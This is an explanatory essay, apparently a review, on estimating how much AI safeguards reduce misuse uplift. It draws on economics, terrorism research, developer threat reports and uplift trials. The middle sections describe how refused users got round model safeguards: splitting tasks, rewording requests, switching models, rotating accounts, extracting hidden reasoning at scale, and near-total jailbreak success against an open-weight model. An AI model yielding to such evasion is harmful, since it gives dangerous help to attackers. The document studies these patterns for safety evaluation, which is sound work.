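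Lucas's followers responded by building models from "deep" parameters, such as tastes and technology, that should not change with policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that these models can fail too. If the economist has misjudged what people want, what constrains them, or how they form expectations, the supposedly deep parameters will shift when policy does. They found that some forward-looking models were less stable across changes in American monetary policy than the simple models they were meant to replace, and fitted the data less well. They added that even a model that stayed stable through past policy changes may fail under a future one.

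The same warning applies to a model of misuse built on an attacker's goals and budget. If the modeller assumes that attackers want the most casualties, but some mainly want notoriety, the model will wrongly predict which of them give up. Lawrence Klein, whose model was one of Lucas's targets, proposed studying empirically how people form expectations instead of assuming that they do so rationally, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues. Applied to misuse, this would mean recording what people do after a refusal under several sets of safeguards. That approach is slower than deriving their behaviour from theory, but it doesn't depend on guessing their motives correctly.

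### Goodhart's law and two ideas from machine learning

People often confuse the Lucas critique with *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

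Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap when a government exploits a regularity, as in the inflation example, and Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) describes the critique in those terms. But each can occur without the other. Suppose a developer sets a target of refusing 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests and trains its model until it meets that target. Goodhart's law applies here without the Lucas critique, because the score has lost much of its value as a measure of safety before any attacker has reacted. In the example of the bans, nobody was aiming at a number, and the forecast failed because the participants' behaviour changed.

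Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied a narrower problem in *Strategic Classification*. A designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person may then alter their own features, at a cost, to get a better result. In a simplified version, a person with features *x* presents altered features *x′*, chosen to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where *f* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and *c* is the cost of the alteration. The designer should foresee this and choose the rule accordingly. A filter on a chatbot is a natural case, since a user can reword a request without changing its purpose, and the cost is mostly his time. But the people in this model know the rule and respond perfectly to it, which is a better description of an expert who has studied the filter than of a novice who is guessing.

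*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), covers any case where using a predictive model changes the data it will later have to predict. If *λ* is the deployed filter, the requests come from a distribution D(λ) that depends on it. A developer who retrains on the latest requests changes the filter, which changes the requests again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth problems, repeated retraining converges to a *stable* point if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. At that point, the model is the best available for the data it produces.

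A filter can be stable under retraining without preventing misuse. If every attacker moved to a competitor's model, the filter would receive only harmless requests and retraining would not change it, but the attackers would continue elsewhere. Both papers are mainly about how to design a good classifier. An uplift trial has to forecast what people will do under given safeguards, which is closer to Lucas's problem.

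### The 2008 review of bioterrorism risk

This problem had already arisen in a case of misuse by 2006, when the US Department of Homeland Security completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment comparing the risks from 28 biological agents. Its analysts used an event tree, a method engineers had developed for accidents. An analyst lists the steps that lead to a disaster, gives each possible outcome of a step a probability, and multiplies along the branches. Some steps in this tree were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to use, and the analysts gave these fixed probabilities too, based on expert judgement.

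A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). It found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. A valve in a power station fails with some probability regardless of what the operators want, but a terrorist can study the defences and plan around them. The committee recommended models that represent terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American preparations and pursue their own objectives.

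In an invented example, attackers have two routes to the same harm. Experts think that 70% would choose route A, which succeeds 20% of the time, and 30% would choose route B, which succeeds 15% of the time. The government then pays for a defence that cuts route A's success rate to 5%.

| What attackers do | Overall success rate | Apparent benefit of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence: 70% choose A, 30% choose B | 18.5% | – |
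| They keep choosing as before | 8% | 10.5 points |
| Half of those who would have chosen A move to B | 11.5% | 7 points |
| All of them move to B | 15% | 3.5 points |

An analyst who uses the event tree with fixed probabilities would report the 8% and so credit the defence with three times the benefit it has if all the attackers move.

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, developed an alternative with Smith and Moxley in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). In their model, the defender invests first, the attacker then chooses how to attack, and the defender responds. They demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data. That year, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues discussed the dispute in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, and thought it unlikely that any single method would be enough.

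The last row of the table comes from a model in which the attacker always picks his best option. To do that, he has to know that route A has become harder, know his chances on route B, and be able to change his plans. A poorly informed attacker might keep trying the blocked route, which is the assumption behind the 8%. Choosing between those figures requires evidence about how quickly and how often attackers change course.

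## What do real attackers do when a defence blocks them?

The three forecasts for the defence on route A (8%, 11.5% and 15%) differ only in how many attackers change course. Evidence on what attackers do comes from research on terrorism and from AI developers' reports about people they caught misusing their models.

An attacker blocked by a defence can respond in five ways. He can *give up*, or settle for a lesser plan. He can *retry*, perhaps in different words. He can *learn* from the failure and change his approach, or *share* what works with others. Or he can *substitute* another model, tool or plan. Many attackers combine several of these.

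### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that hijackings became far rarer afterwards, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But a count of hijackings can't show whether would-be hijackers gave up or attacked in some other way. Two other economists, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, suspected that they attacked in other ways. They argued that terrorist groups, like firms, have limited resources, so when one kind of attack takes more of them, the groups move to similar kinds.

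Enders and Sandler (1993) tested this idea in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Intervention analysis adds a term for each policy, which is zero until the policy begins. Simplified to a single past quarter, the model is

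attacks this quarter = a + B × (attacks last quarter) + c × policy + chance.

Here "attacks" is a list with one number for each type of attack, *a* sets the usual level of each type, *B* holds the effect of each type on every type in the next quarter, and *c* holds the immediate effect of the policy on each type. The effects build up over time. To use invented numbers, if detectors immediately prevent 3 hijackings a quarter, and each hijacking prevented also prevents 0.4 imitations in the next quarter, hijackings eventually fall by 3 / (1 − 0.4), or 5 a quarter.

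After the detectors came in, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, all rose. Enders and Sandler concluded that some kinds of attack are substitutes, so suppressing one increases another, while others are complements and fall together.

Harm can rise even when the number of attacks falls. In an article by the US science agency NSF, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, the number of recorded incidents may have fallen but the harm to people rose.

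The fall in hijackings is better established than the rise in other attacks. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies introduced between 1973 and 1986, including metal detectors, tighter security at embassies and the American air strike on Libya, and judged metal detectors the most successful. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada, a government department, has summarised a later systematic review. According to its summary, detectors reduce hijackings and *may* displace terrorism into other forms, but there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

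The detectors may not explain the whole fall in hijackings, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers. The data count attacks rather than attackers, so even if kidnappings rose because of the detectors, the kidnappers may not have been the people who would have hijacked planes.

### Groups that work on the defence itself

Some groups try to beat the defence instead of going around it. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007) studied how groups in several past terrorist conflicts responded to defensive technology. The groups changed how they operated, changed their own technology, avoided the defence, or attacked it.

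The Provisional IRA learned and substituted at the same time in Northern Ireland. It set off some of its bombs by radio, and the British Army jammed the signals. The group's engineers changed their equipment, the army adapted its jammers, and the contest continued for years. The group also kept using bombs that didn't depend on radio.

Unlike a lone attacker, the Provisional IRA had engineers who could work on one problem for years. Persistent groups are also overrepresented in the historical record, because a group that disbanded after its first failure leaves little for researchers to study. The IRA case is good evidence that a well-organised group can keep pace with a defence, but it doesn't show much about how many groups try.

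### Users whom a model refuses

AI developers can see what users do after a refusal, at least while those users stay on their service. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reports refusals or blocks in nine of these operations, not counting those by companies that tried to copy its models.

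| Who | What the safeguards stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | He attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead |
| A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a defamatory dossier | It negotiated milder wording |
| A police academy student in China | A report on people the authorities wanted to control | The student asked again and got guidance naming ten private citizens |
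| An Iranian developer of spying software | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | The developer split the work into smaller tasks, which the safeguards stopped less consistently |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Many requests | They hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| A platform serving virologists | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | The platform sent refused requests to another developer's model |
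| A researcher on bird flu | High-risk requests to the stronger models | The researcher worked with Anthropic's weakest models |
| A Chinese operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria | Help with covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Not reported |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Not reported |

The users reworded or scaled down the request in three of the nine operations, split up the work in two, and moved to another model in two. The propagandist gave up his most extreme request, but Anthropic doesn't describe any refused user who abandoned the whole project.

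A static test of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests would have shown Claude refusing 90% of them, but it would not have covered the work he had split up.

Other developers have seen some of the same behaviour. Google (2025) reported that some attackers lied to its model about who they were. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) emphasised that the company's models had consistently refused malicious requests in the cyber cases it investigated, and found no evidence that they had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. But refusals alone don't show what the refused users did afterwards.

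### Learning and sharing

The clearest example of attackers learning comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories of doing this covertly with Claude, which has safeguards to keep its detailed reasoning hidden. One laboratory ran a test of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting that reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

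This resembles the automated searches that broke the twelve published defences, except that the attacker was real. The evidence comes from a competitor of the accused laboratories. Also, a company with thousands of accounts and a training budget is very unlike a novice.

Attackers also adapt to defences other than a model's refusals. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software detected its malware and kept modifying the malware until it was no longer detected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. AI may therefore make adaptation easier, including for people who couldn't have rewritten the software themselves.

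The evidence that attackers share their methods is thinner, and much of it concerns how to use a model rather than how to get past its safeguards. One person in an influence operation was building a course to teach others his workflow. A Chinese state security bureau described its procedure in an internal manual, which included an instruction for Claude to play an intelligence analyst.

The virologists' platform is a stronger case. Its developer built the mechanism that sent refused requests elsewhere, and the platform served dozens of researchers, so one person's workaround benefited users who may have known nothing about the safeguards.

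### Changing account, model or plan

Users who lose an account often get another. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Bans are therefore a weak obstacle for an organisation with a supply of accounts, and the Bangladeshi case shows that some individuals can get around them too.

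Developers seldom learn that a user has switched to a competitor, because the user finishes the work there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user returned a few weeks later for help with a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines. If the user had not come back, OpenAI would have recorded a refusal and might have counted it as a success.

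Attackers don't always choose the least restricted tool. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that two groups of users, probably in China, relied on ChatGPT even though the Chinese strategy OpenAI had described favours local models. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one group. OpenAI could not say why the groups had chosen an American model.

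Switching to a weaker model can also leave the attacker with less help. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The safeguards didn't stop the work, but they probably reduced the uplift. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, so their reasons for persisting may differ from a terrorist's.

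### Capable models with weak safeguards

How much an attacker loses by switching depends on what else is available. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't ban users or fix copies they have already downloaded.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in *Security Stress Test*. The model blocked every high-risk request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when they asked directly. They then tried three kinds of bypass that needed no advanced expertise, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

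They put the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes for the quickest bypass and two and a half hours for the slowest. Someone had already posted the quickest on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. Sharing bypasses makes it easier to switch to this model, because the attacker doesn't need to discover one himself.

The researchers were not novices, and they estimated the effort themselves. A novice might not know that a public bypass exists, or might not recognise a wrong answer. As in the tests of the twelve defences, a bypass counted as a success if the model answered.

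A US government centre tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On that estimate, safeguards on a leading model may deny an attacker only about the latest eight months of progress, if he knows about the alternative and can use it. Such a model may therefore belong in the control arm too, like the rival model in the invented trial.

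### The people nobody counts

The threat reports describe only a selection of the users whom the developers detected. Anthropic calls its cases "the most notable and novel" rather than typical. The company's broader dataset covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. A person who asks once, gets a refusal and leaves would seldom appear in it.

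The effect on the apparent rate of persistence can be very large. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people who ask for help with something harmful, and 100 of them try again while 900 leave. The developer detects half of those who try again, because they produce a long record of attempts, but only 1% of those who leave.

| | Number refused | Number detected |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 100 | 50 |
| Leave | 900 | 9 |
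| Total | 1,000 | 59 |
| Share who try again | 10% | 85% |

These numbers are invented, but any developer that finds persistent users more easily than others will overestimate the share who persist. If organisers based a trial on the reported share, their volunteers would be far too persistent to represent everyone who asks, though more realistic as a sample of only the committed.

Some of the 900 who leave have given up, and others have gone to another model, a search engine or a textbook. The developer can't tell them apart, so it can't measure how often its safeguards deter people. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary, adds that skilled attackers may avoid Anthropic's models altogether because the company monitors them. Those attackers would not be counted among the 1,000 at all.

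The evidence is therefore much stronger for some kinds of attacker than for others.

| Response | Organised groups and companies | Skilled individuals | Lone novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | Some settle for less; nobody has measured how many stop | Not measured | Not measured, though probably common |
| Retry | Well attested | Attested | A few cases at most, such as the police academy student |
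| Learn | Well attested | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Little evidence |
| Share | Attested, mostly for methods of using models | Attested through resellers and public bypasses | Public bypasses exist; how many novices find them is unknown |
| Substitute | Well attested, in terrorism and in AI misuse | Attested | The alternatives exist; how many novices use them is unknown |

The case for adaptation by organised groups is strong enough that a safeguarded arm whose participants stop at the first refusal would represent them poorly. It is much less clear what behaviour would represent a lone novice. He has no engineers and perhaps little money, and several of the best-documented responses require both. But public bypasses and weakly safeguarded models reduce the skill he needs, and rephrasing a refused request takes almost none.

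## How have uplift trials treated safeguards so far?

Few uplift trials have produced evidence of what a lone novice does after a refusal, although their organisers are well placed to observe it. Most organisers wanted to know how much a model could help, so they removed some or all of its safeguards. Those who left safeguards on learned little about how people dealt with them.

The conclusions a trial can support about residual uplift depend on which version of the model participants used, whether anyone taught or paid them to get past refusals, how long they had, and whether they could share what worked. Published accounts don't always report all four.

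### Three trials from 2024

The models in the 2024 trials are long out of date, so their results are now history. The designs are still instructive.

RAND had 15 cells, or small teams, plan a biological attack. Some cells had only the internet, and others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues, who survey earlier trials, report no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so if the model had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur nearly two times in three. Because people worked in cells, one member's discovery could help the others, as it can in a real group. But 15 cells is a small sample. A finding of no uplift is also ambiguous when participants use only a safeguarded model, because the model may have had nothing useful to add or its safeguards may have blocked useful answers.

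OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students for its GPT-4 trial and compared those with the model and the internet to those with only the internet. The experts used a research version that answered without refusing, while the students used the ordinary one, so the trial was in effect a helpful-only comparison for experts and a safeguarded comparison for students. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites this result and RAND's as limited evidence that general-purpose models added much beyond the internet.

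The difference between the experts' uplift and the students' does not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the two groups differed in skill as well as in the version of the model they used. Experts can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, and students may never ask anything the model would refuse.

Anthropic's trial with Claude 3 avoided this problem. It divided 30 experts among three arms and covered both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version. This design can yield all three comparisons, including residual uplift. Anthropic found no significant uplift, so there was little for the safeguards to reduce.

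The trial was also far too small to measure residual uplift. If each arm had ten people, and one succeeded in one arm and six in another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. A difference of 50 percentage points could therefore go undetected. The safeguards in the invented trial of 600 people removed 13 percentage points.

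### Claude Opus 4 and two laboratory pilots

In 2025, Anthropic found much more uplift in a trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

The 2.53 figure comes from a helpful-only arm, so it doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards. It did contribute to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. Without a safeguarded arm, the trial can't narrow down how much uplift remained under that standard, which could have been anywhere from almost none to nearly the full amount.

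Two pilots tested uplift in a real laboratory instead of on paper. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the other, which had five people in each arm. Its results leaned towards the group with AI, but a trial of ten people can't establish much.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that together imitate the making of a virus, using harmless materials. The main measure was whether a participant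 completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Participants in the model arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and switch between them. The organisers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out partway through. The models ran without filters, but that doesn't undo their training to refuse, so this may not have been a fully helpful-only arm. It was probably close to one in practice, because growing a standard cell line is routine laboratory work that models are unlikely to refuse to help with.

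The trial nearly ruled out two of the five responses to a blocked request. Participants could not share what they learned, because the organisers blocked e-mail and messaging and made discussion forums read-only. They also couldn't work on the tasks between sessions, which limited how much they could learn. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, including how to write good prompts, but the training was general and used no examples from the study.

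Pay may have made the volunteers more persistent than a novice working alone. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Model use varied widely, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis.

The result suggests there was little uplift for safeguards to prevent, but the evidence is weak because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the observed rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With a control rate of 6.6%, the upper end would mean a success rate of about 17% with models, an uplift of more than 10 points.

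The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the model arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the control arm (p = 0.059). Participants with models also got further on average through the steps of the other tasks. Pooling all the tasks statistically, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the results as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users may do better.

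### A trial in which refusals hardly seemed to matter

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants used models with safeguards, so this trial comes closer than the others to measuring residual uplift.

The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with no laboratory work. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and usually did one long coding task each, with or without models. The time limit ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours, depending on the task.

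Average accuracy rose from about 5% in the control condition to just over 17% with models, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of 12 percentage points. The trial's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, seems to be an odds ratio. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

The finding that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty with safeguards was inferred from their written reflections. Nobody asked them whether they had met refusals. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph, and the instructions invited them to mention moments when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating. A language model then marked 10.4% of participants as having reported a struggle with safety filters, and the 89.6% are everyone else.

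Participants who were refused once, reworded the question and carried on might not have mentioned it. Nor would they complain about a safeguard that made an answer vaguer without their noticing. The automatic marking was also unreliable at identifying refusals. It recorded refusals by a language model in the notes of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of control participants, who had no model.

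The percentages don't fit the number of participants either. Only 57 people took part, but 89.6% corresponds to 69 out of 77, and the other shares in the model condition also fit a base of 77. The organisers may have counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each set of tasks. The figure is best read as a sign that complaints about safeguards were uncommon in the notes.

If the marking was nevertheless accurate, and the 10.4% got nothing from the models and did no better than the control condition, the others would need an accuracy of about 18.4% to bring the average up to 17%. In the crude model of the safeguarded arm, *q* would be 0.896, and the uplift without safeguards would be 13.4 percentage points instead of 12. The safeguards would then have removed only about a tenth of the uplift.

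A value of *q* that high could mean either that participants met refusals and got past them easily or that they seldom met refusals. Several features of the trial suggest that the second was common.

- **The questions.** Most came from existing tests of biological knowledge, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods. A provider that refused all of these would also turn away a great many students and scientists.
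- **The choice of models.** Participants could put the same question to models from several developers, so a refusal from one cost them little. The trial therefore measured the uplift left by a whole market of safeguards, rather than by any one company's.
- **The dates.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, with its stricter safeguards, about halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which may have made the refusals they did meet easier to handle. Participants had no particular financial reason to persist. They were paid by the hour ($50 for the technical group and $28 for the others), and most of those doing the written tasks had no performance incentive.

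More frequent refusals may have cancelled the uplift on one set of problems, a long virology exercise. When the organisers ran four models on it without any human help, two refused most or all of the requests. It was also the only set on which novices with models did no better than the control group, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the organisers had also given every participant the key scientific paper, which would by itself reduce the advantage of having a model, and the data aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

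The organisers concluded that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in biology. The trial doesn't establish this, because it had no helpful-only arm to show how much better people would have done without safeguards. Novices with models often scored lower than the same models working alone, which may have been due to inexperience, misplaced distrust of the models or, in part, the safeguards. The organisers also suggested that misleading answers may deter attackers better than refusals, since a refusal is easy to recognise and prompts a determined person to look elsewhere. AI developers have seen some refused users do this, but no arm of the trial tested whether misleading answers are a better deterrent.

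If refusals really did hinder so few people, how attackers adapt was almost irrelevant to this trial. A persistent participant and one who quits at the first refusal get the same results if neither is refused. Residual uplift would then be close to the model's full uplift, and a trial with ordinary volunteers would measure it fairly well. The 12 points are therefore a reasonable guide to the residual uplift of mid-2025 models on questions like these, but a poor guide to models with safeguards that block more requests.

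### Amazon's unreleased model

Amazon and Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model in the trial where 527 participants planned attacks on paper. The organisers called the model FarSite, so participants didn't know whose it was. Gupta and colleagues never state whether its refusals and filters were switched on, but they warn readers not to take the results as evidence that the model is available without safeguards. The warning suggests that the tested version had fewer safeguards than the public one.

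The trial had three groups in each of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. One group worked for six hours with a search engine, and another worked for six hours with the model. The third spent six hours with a search engine, then came back on a second day and spent four hours using the model to improve its plan. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in revising one. But no group came back to revise its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could come from the four extra hours.

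Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model improved the same score for both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift, in sharp contrast to Anthropic's result for Opus 4, although the two trials used different models, scores and numbers of people.

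After these results, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filter. Amazon then repeated the test and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is the closest any of these trials comes to comparing a model before and after safeguards, though three things limit it as a measure of residual uplift.

First, "below the threshold" covers a wide range of results. Experts rated a plan's likelihood of success from 0% to 100%, so an average gain of 9 points would not count as material. Neither would residual uplift of 2 or 6 points, as in the invented example. Second, Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the repeated test, so readers can't tell whether the uplift vanished or fell just below the threshold.

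The third limit is that the volunteers may have met new refusals and gone back to the search engine. That would lower the measured uplift even if a committed attacker could still have misused the model. The instructions volunteers received might have affected whether they gave up. A facilitator for every 5 to 15 people checked on progress and solved technical problems, but the paper doesn't describe any advice about refusals. It also doesn't count refusals, although participants with access to the model had 6,829 conversations with it. A count could have shown how many people met refusals and how many tried again.

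The time limit also favours the safeguards. The organisers told the experts who scored the plans that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and asked them not to mark down plans written in note form. This makes up for hurried writing, but not for participants having less time than a real attacker to try to get past a safeguard.

### Testing safeguards without an uplift trial

Developers and researchers also measure safeguards without running uplift trials. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam, the company's first open-weight model, declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A refusal rate doesn't measure what users do after a refusal. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also alter it, so the rate for the released model may not hold for an attacker's copy.

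*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examines which part of a safeguarded system changed the answer a user received, which human trials have mostly not recorded. It compares benchmark results for biology assistants under different forms of access, and separates the effect of the provider's own behaviour from that of checks added downstream. No people took part, so "uplift" there means a change in a benchmark score, and the paper states that claims about human capability need other evidence. Trial organisers could use the method to identify which safeguard their participants ran into, but not to learn how participants would respond to it.

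### The trials compared

The table covers the main trials that compared a model with ordinary tools. The 2024 rows come from the survey by Gupta and colleagues, and a dash marks a detail that the survey does not include.

These trials are better evidence of how much models can help people than of how much safeguards reduce that help. Uplift was large for questions answered at a computer and small or absent in the laboratory, a contrast that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also draws. Safeguards therefore had more uplift to prevent in the computer tasks than in the laboratory work.

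None of the trials combined a control arm, a helpful-only arm and a safeguarded arm with enough people to measure residual uplift. Size is an obstacle because organisers would need about 3,800 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, as in the invented trial. They would also need to record what participants did after a refusal.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Safeguards | Time allowed | Evidence about residual uplift |
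|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 cells | Models from summer 2023 | – | – | Very little: no significant uplift, and few cells |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | – | Weak: only the students met safeguards, and uplift was at most mild |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts in three arms | Claude 3 | On in the ordinary version, off in the helpful-only version | – | Right comparisons, but far too few people |
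| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Off | Up to two days | None: it measured the uplift available to be removed |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Released models from three companies | Filters off | 39 sessions of four hours | Indirect: little uplift to remove, with wide uncertainty |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Released models from several companies | On | Up to 13 hours a task | The most direct: about 12 points on computer tasks, with few complaints about refusals |
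| Amazon, 2026 | 527 people with a little knowledge | One unreleased model | Not stated; strengthened before a repeat test | Six hours, plus four for one group | Suggestive: uplift fell below a threshold, but without published figures |

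## How is the effort of getting past safeguards measured, before and after release?

Uplift trials have recorded little about what people do after a refusal, but developers and government institutes also test safeguards directly by asking skilled people to get past them and recording how long it takes. These tests can show how much effort a persistent attacker would need, which most uplift trials haven't measured. They can't measure residual uplift on their own, because participants don't have to complete a harmful task or an imitation of one.

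The *evasion cost* is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered. Suppose a project requires 50 dangerous answers. An attacker who needs a new bypass for every request, at two hours each, spends 100 hours. An attacker who finds a universal bypass in seven hours, and then applies it to each request in five minutes, spends about 11 hours. Developers therefore worry most about universal bypasses.

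### Planning the test

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers evaluate their safeguards in five steps.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions about those attackers.
2. List the safeguards that the released product will have.
3. Gather evidence that those safeguards are strong enough.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly after release.
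5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

In the first step, a developer turns its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. If the rules forbid malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must stop people from using the model for them. The choice of which attackers to defend against matters just as much, because safeguards that stop a novice with an afternoon may not stop an expert with a month. The written argument in the last step can be a safety case, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the one by Clymer and colleagues as an example.

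Evidence for the third step can come from static tests, automated attacks or a red team. The Institute wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or check the developer's. Red teams can attack a single safeguard or the whole system. The whole system needs its own test because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, faults can arise between parts that work correctly in isolation.

### Choosing, paying and timing a red team

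*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind, in which Anthropic's researchers used filters to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set ten such questions and offered a cash bounty to anyone who found a way to get them all answered.

They recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. The group included academics, professional testers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the filters at least three times.

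Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the ten questions their bypass got the model to answer. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing, so the chance of a large prize was probably a stronger incentive than the average earnings.

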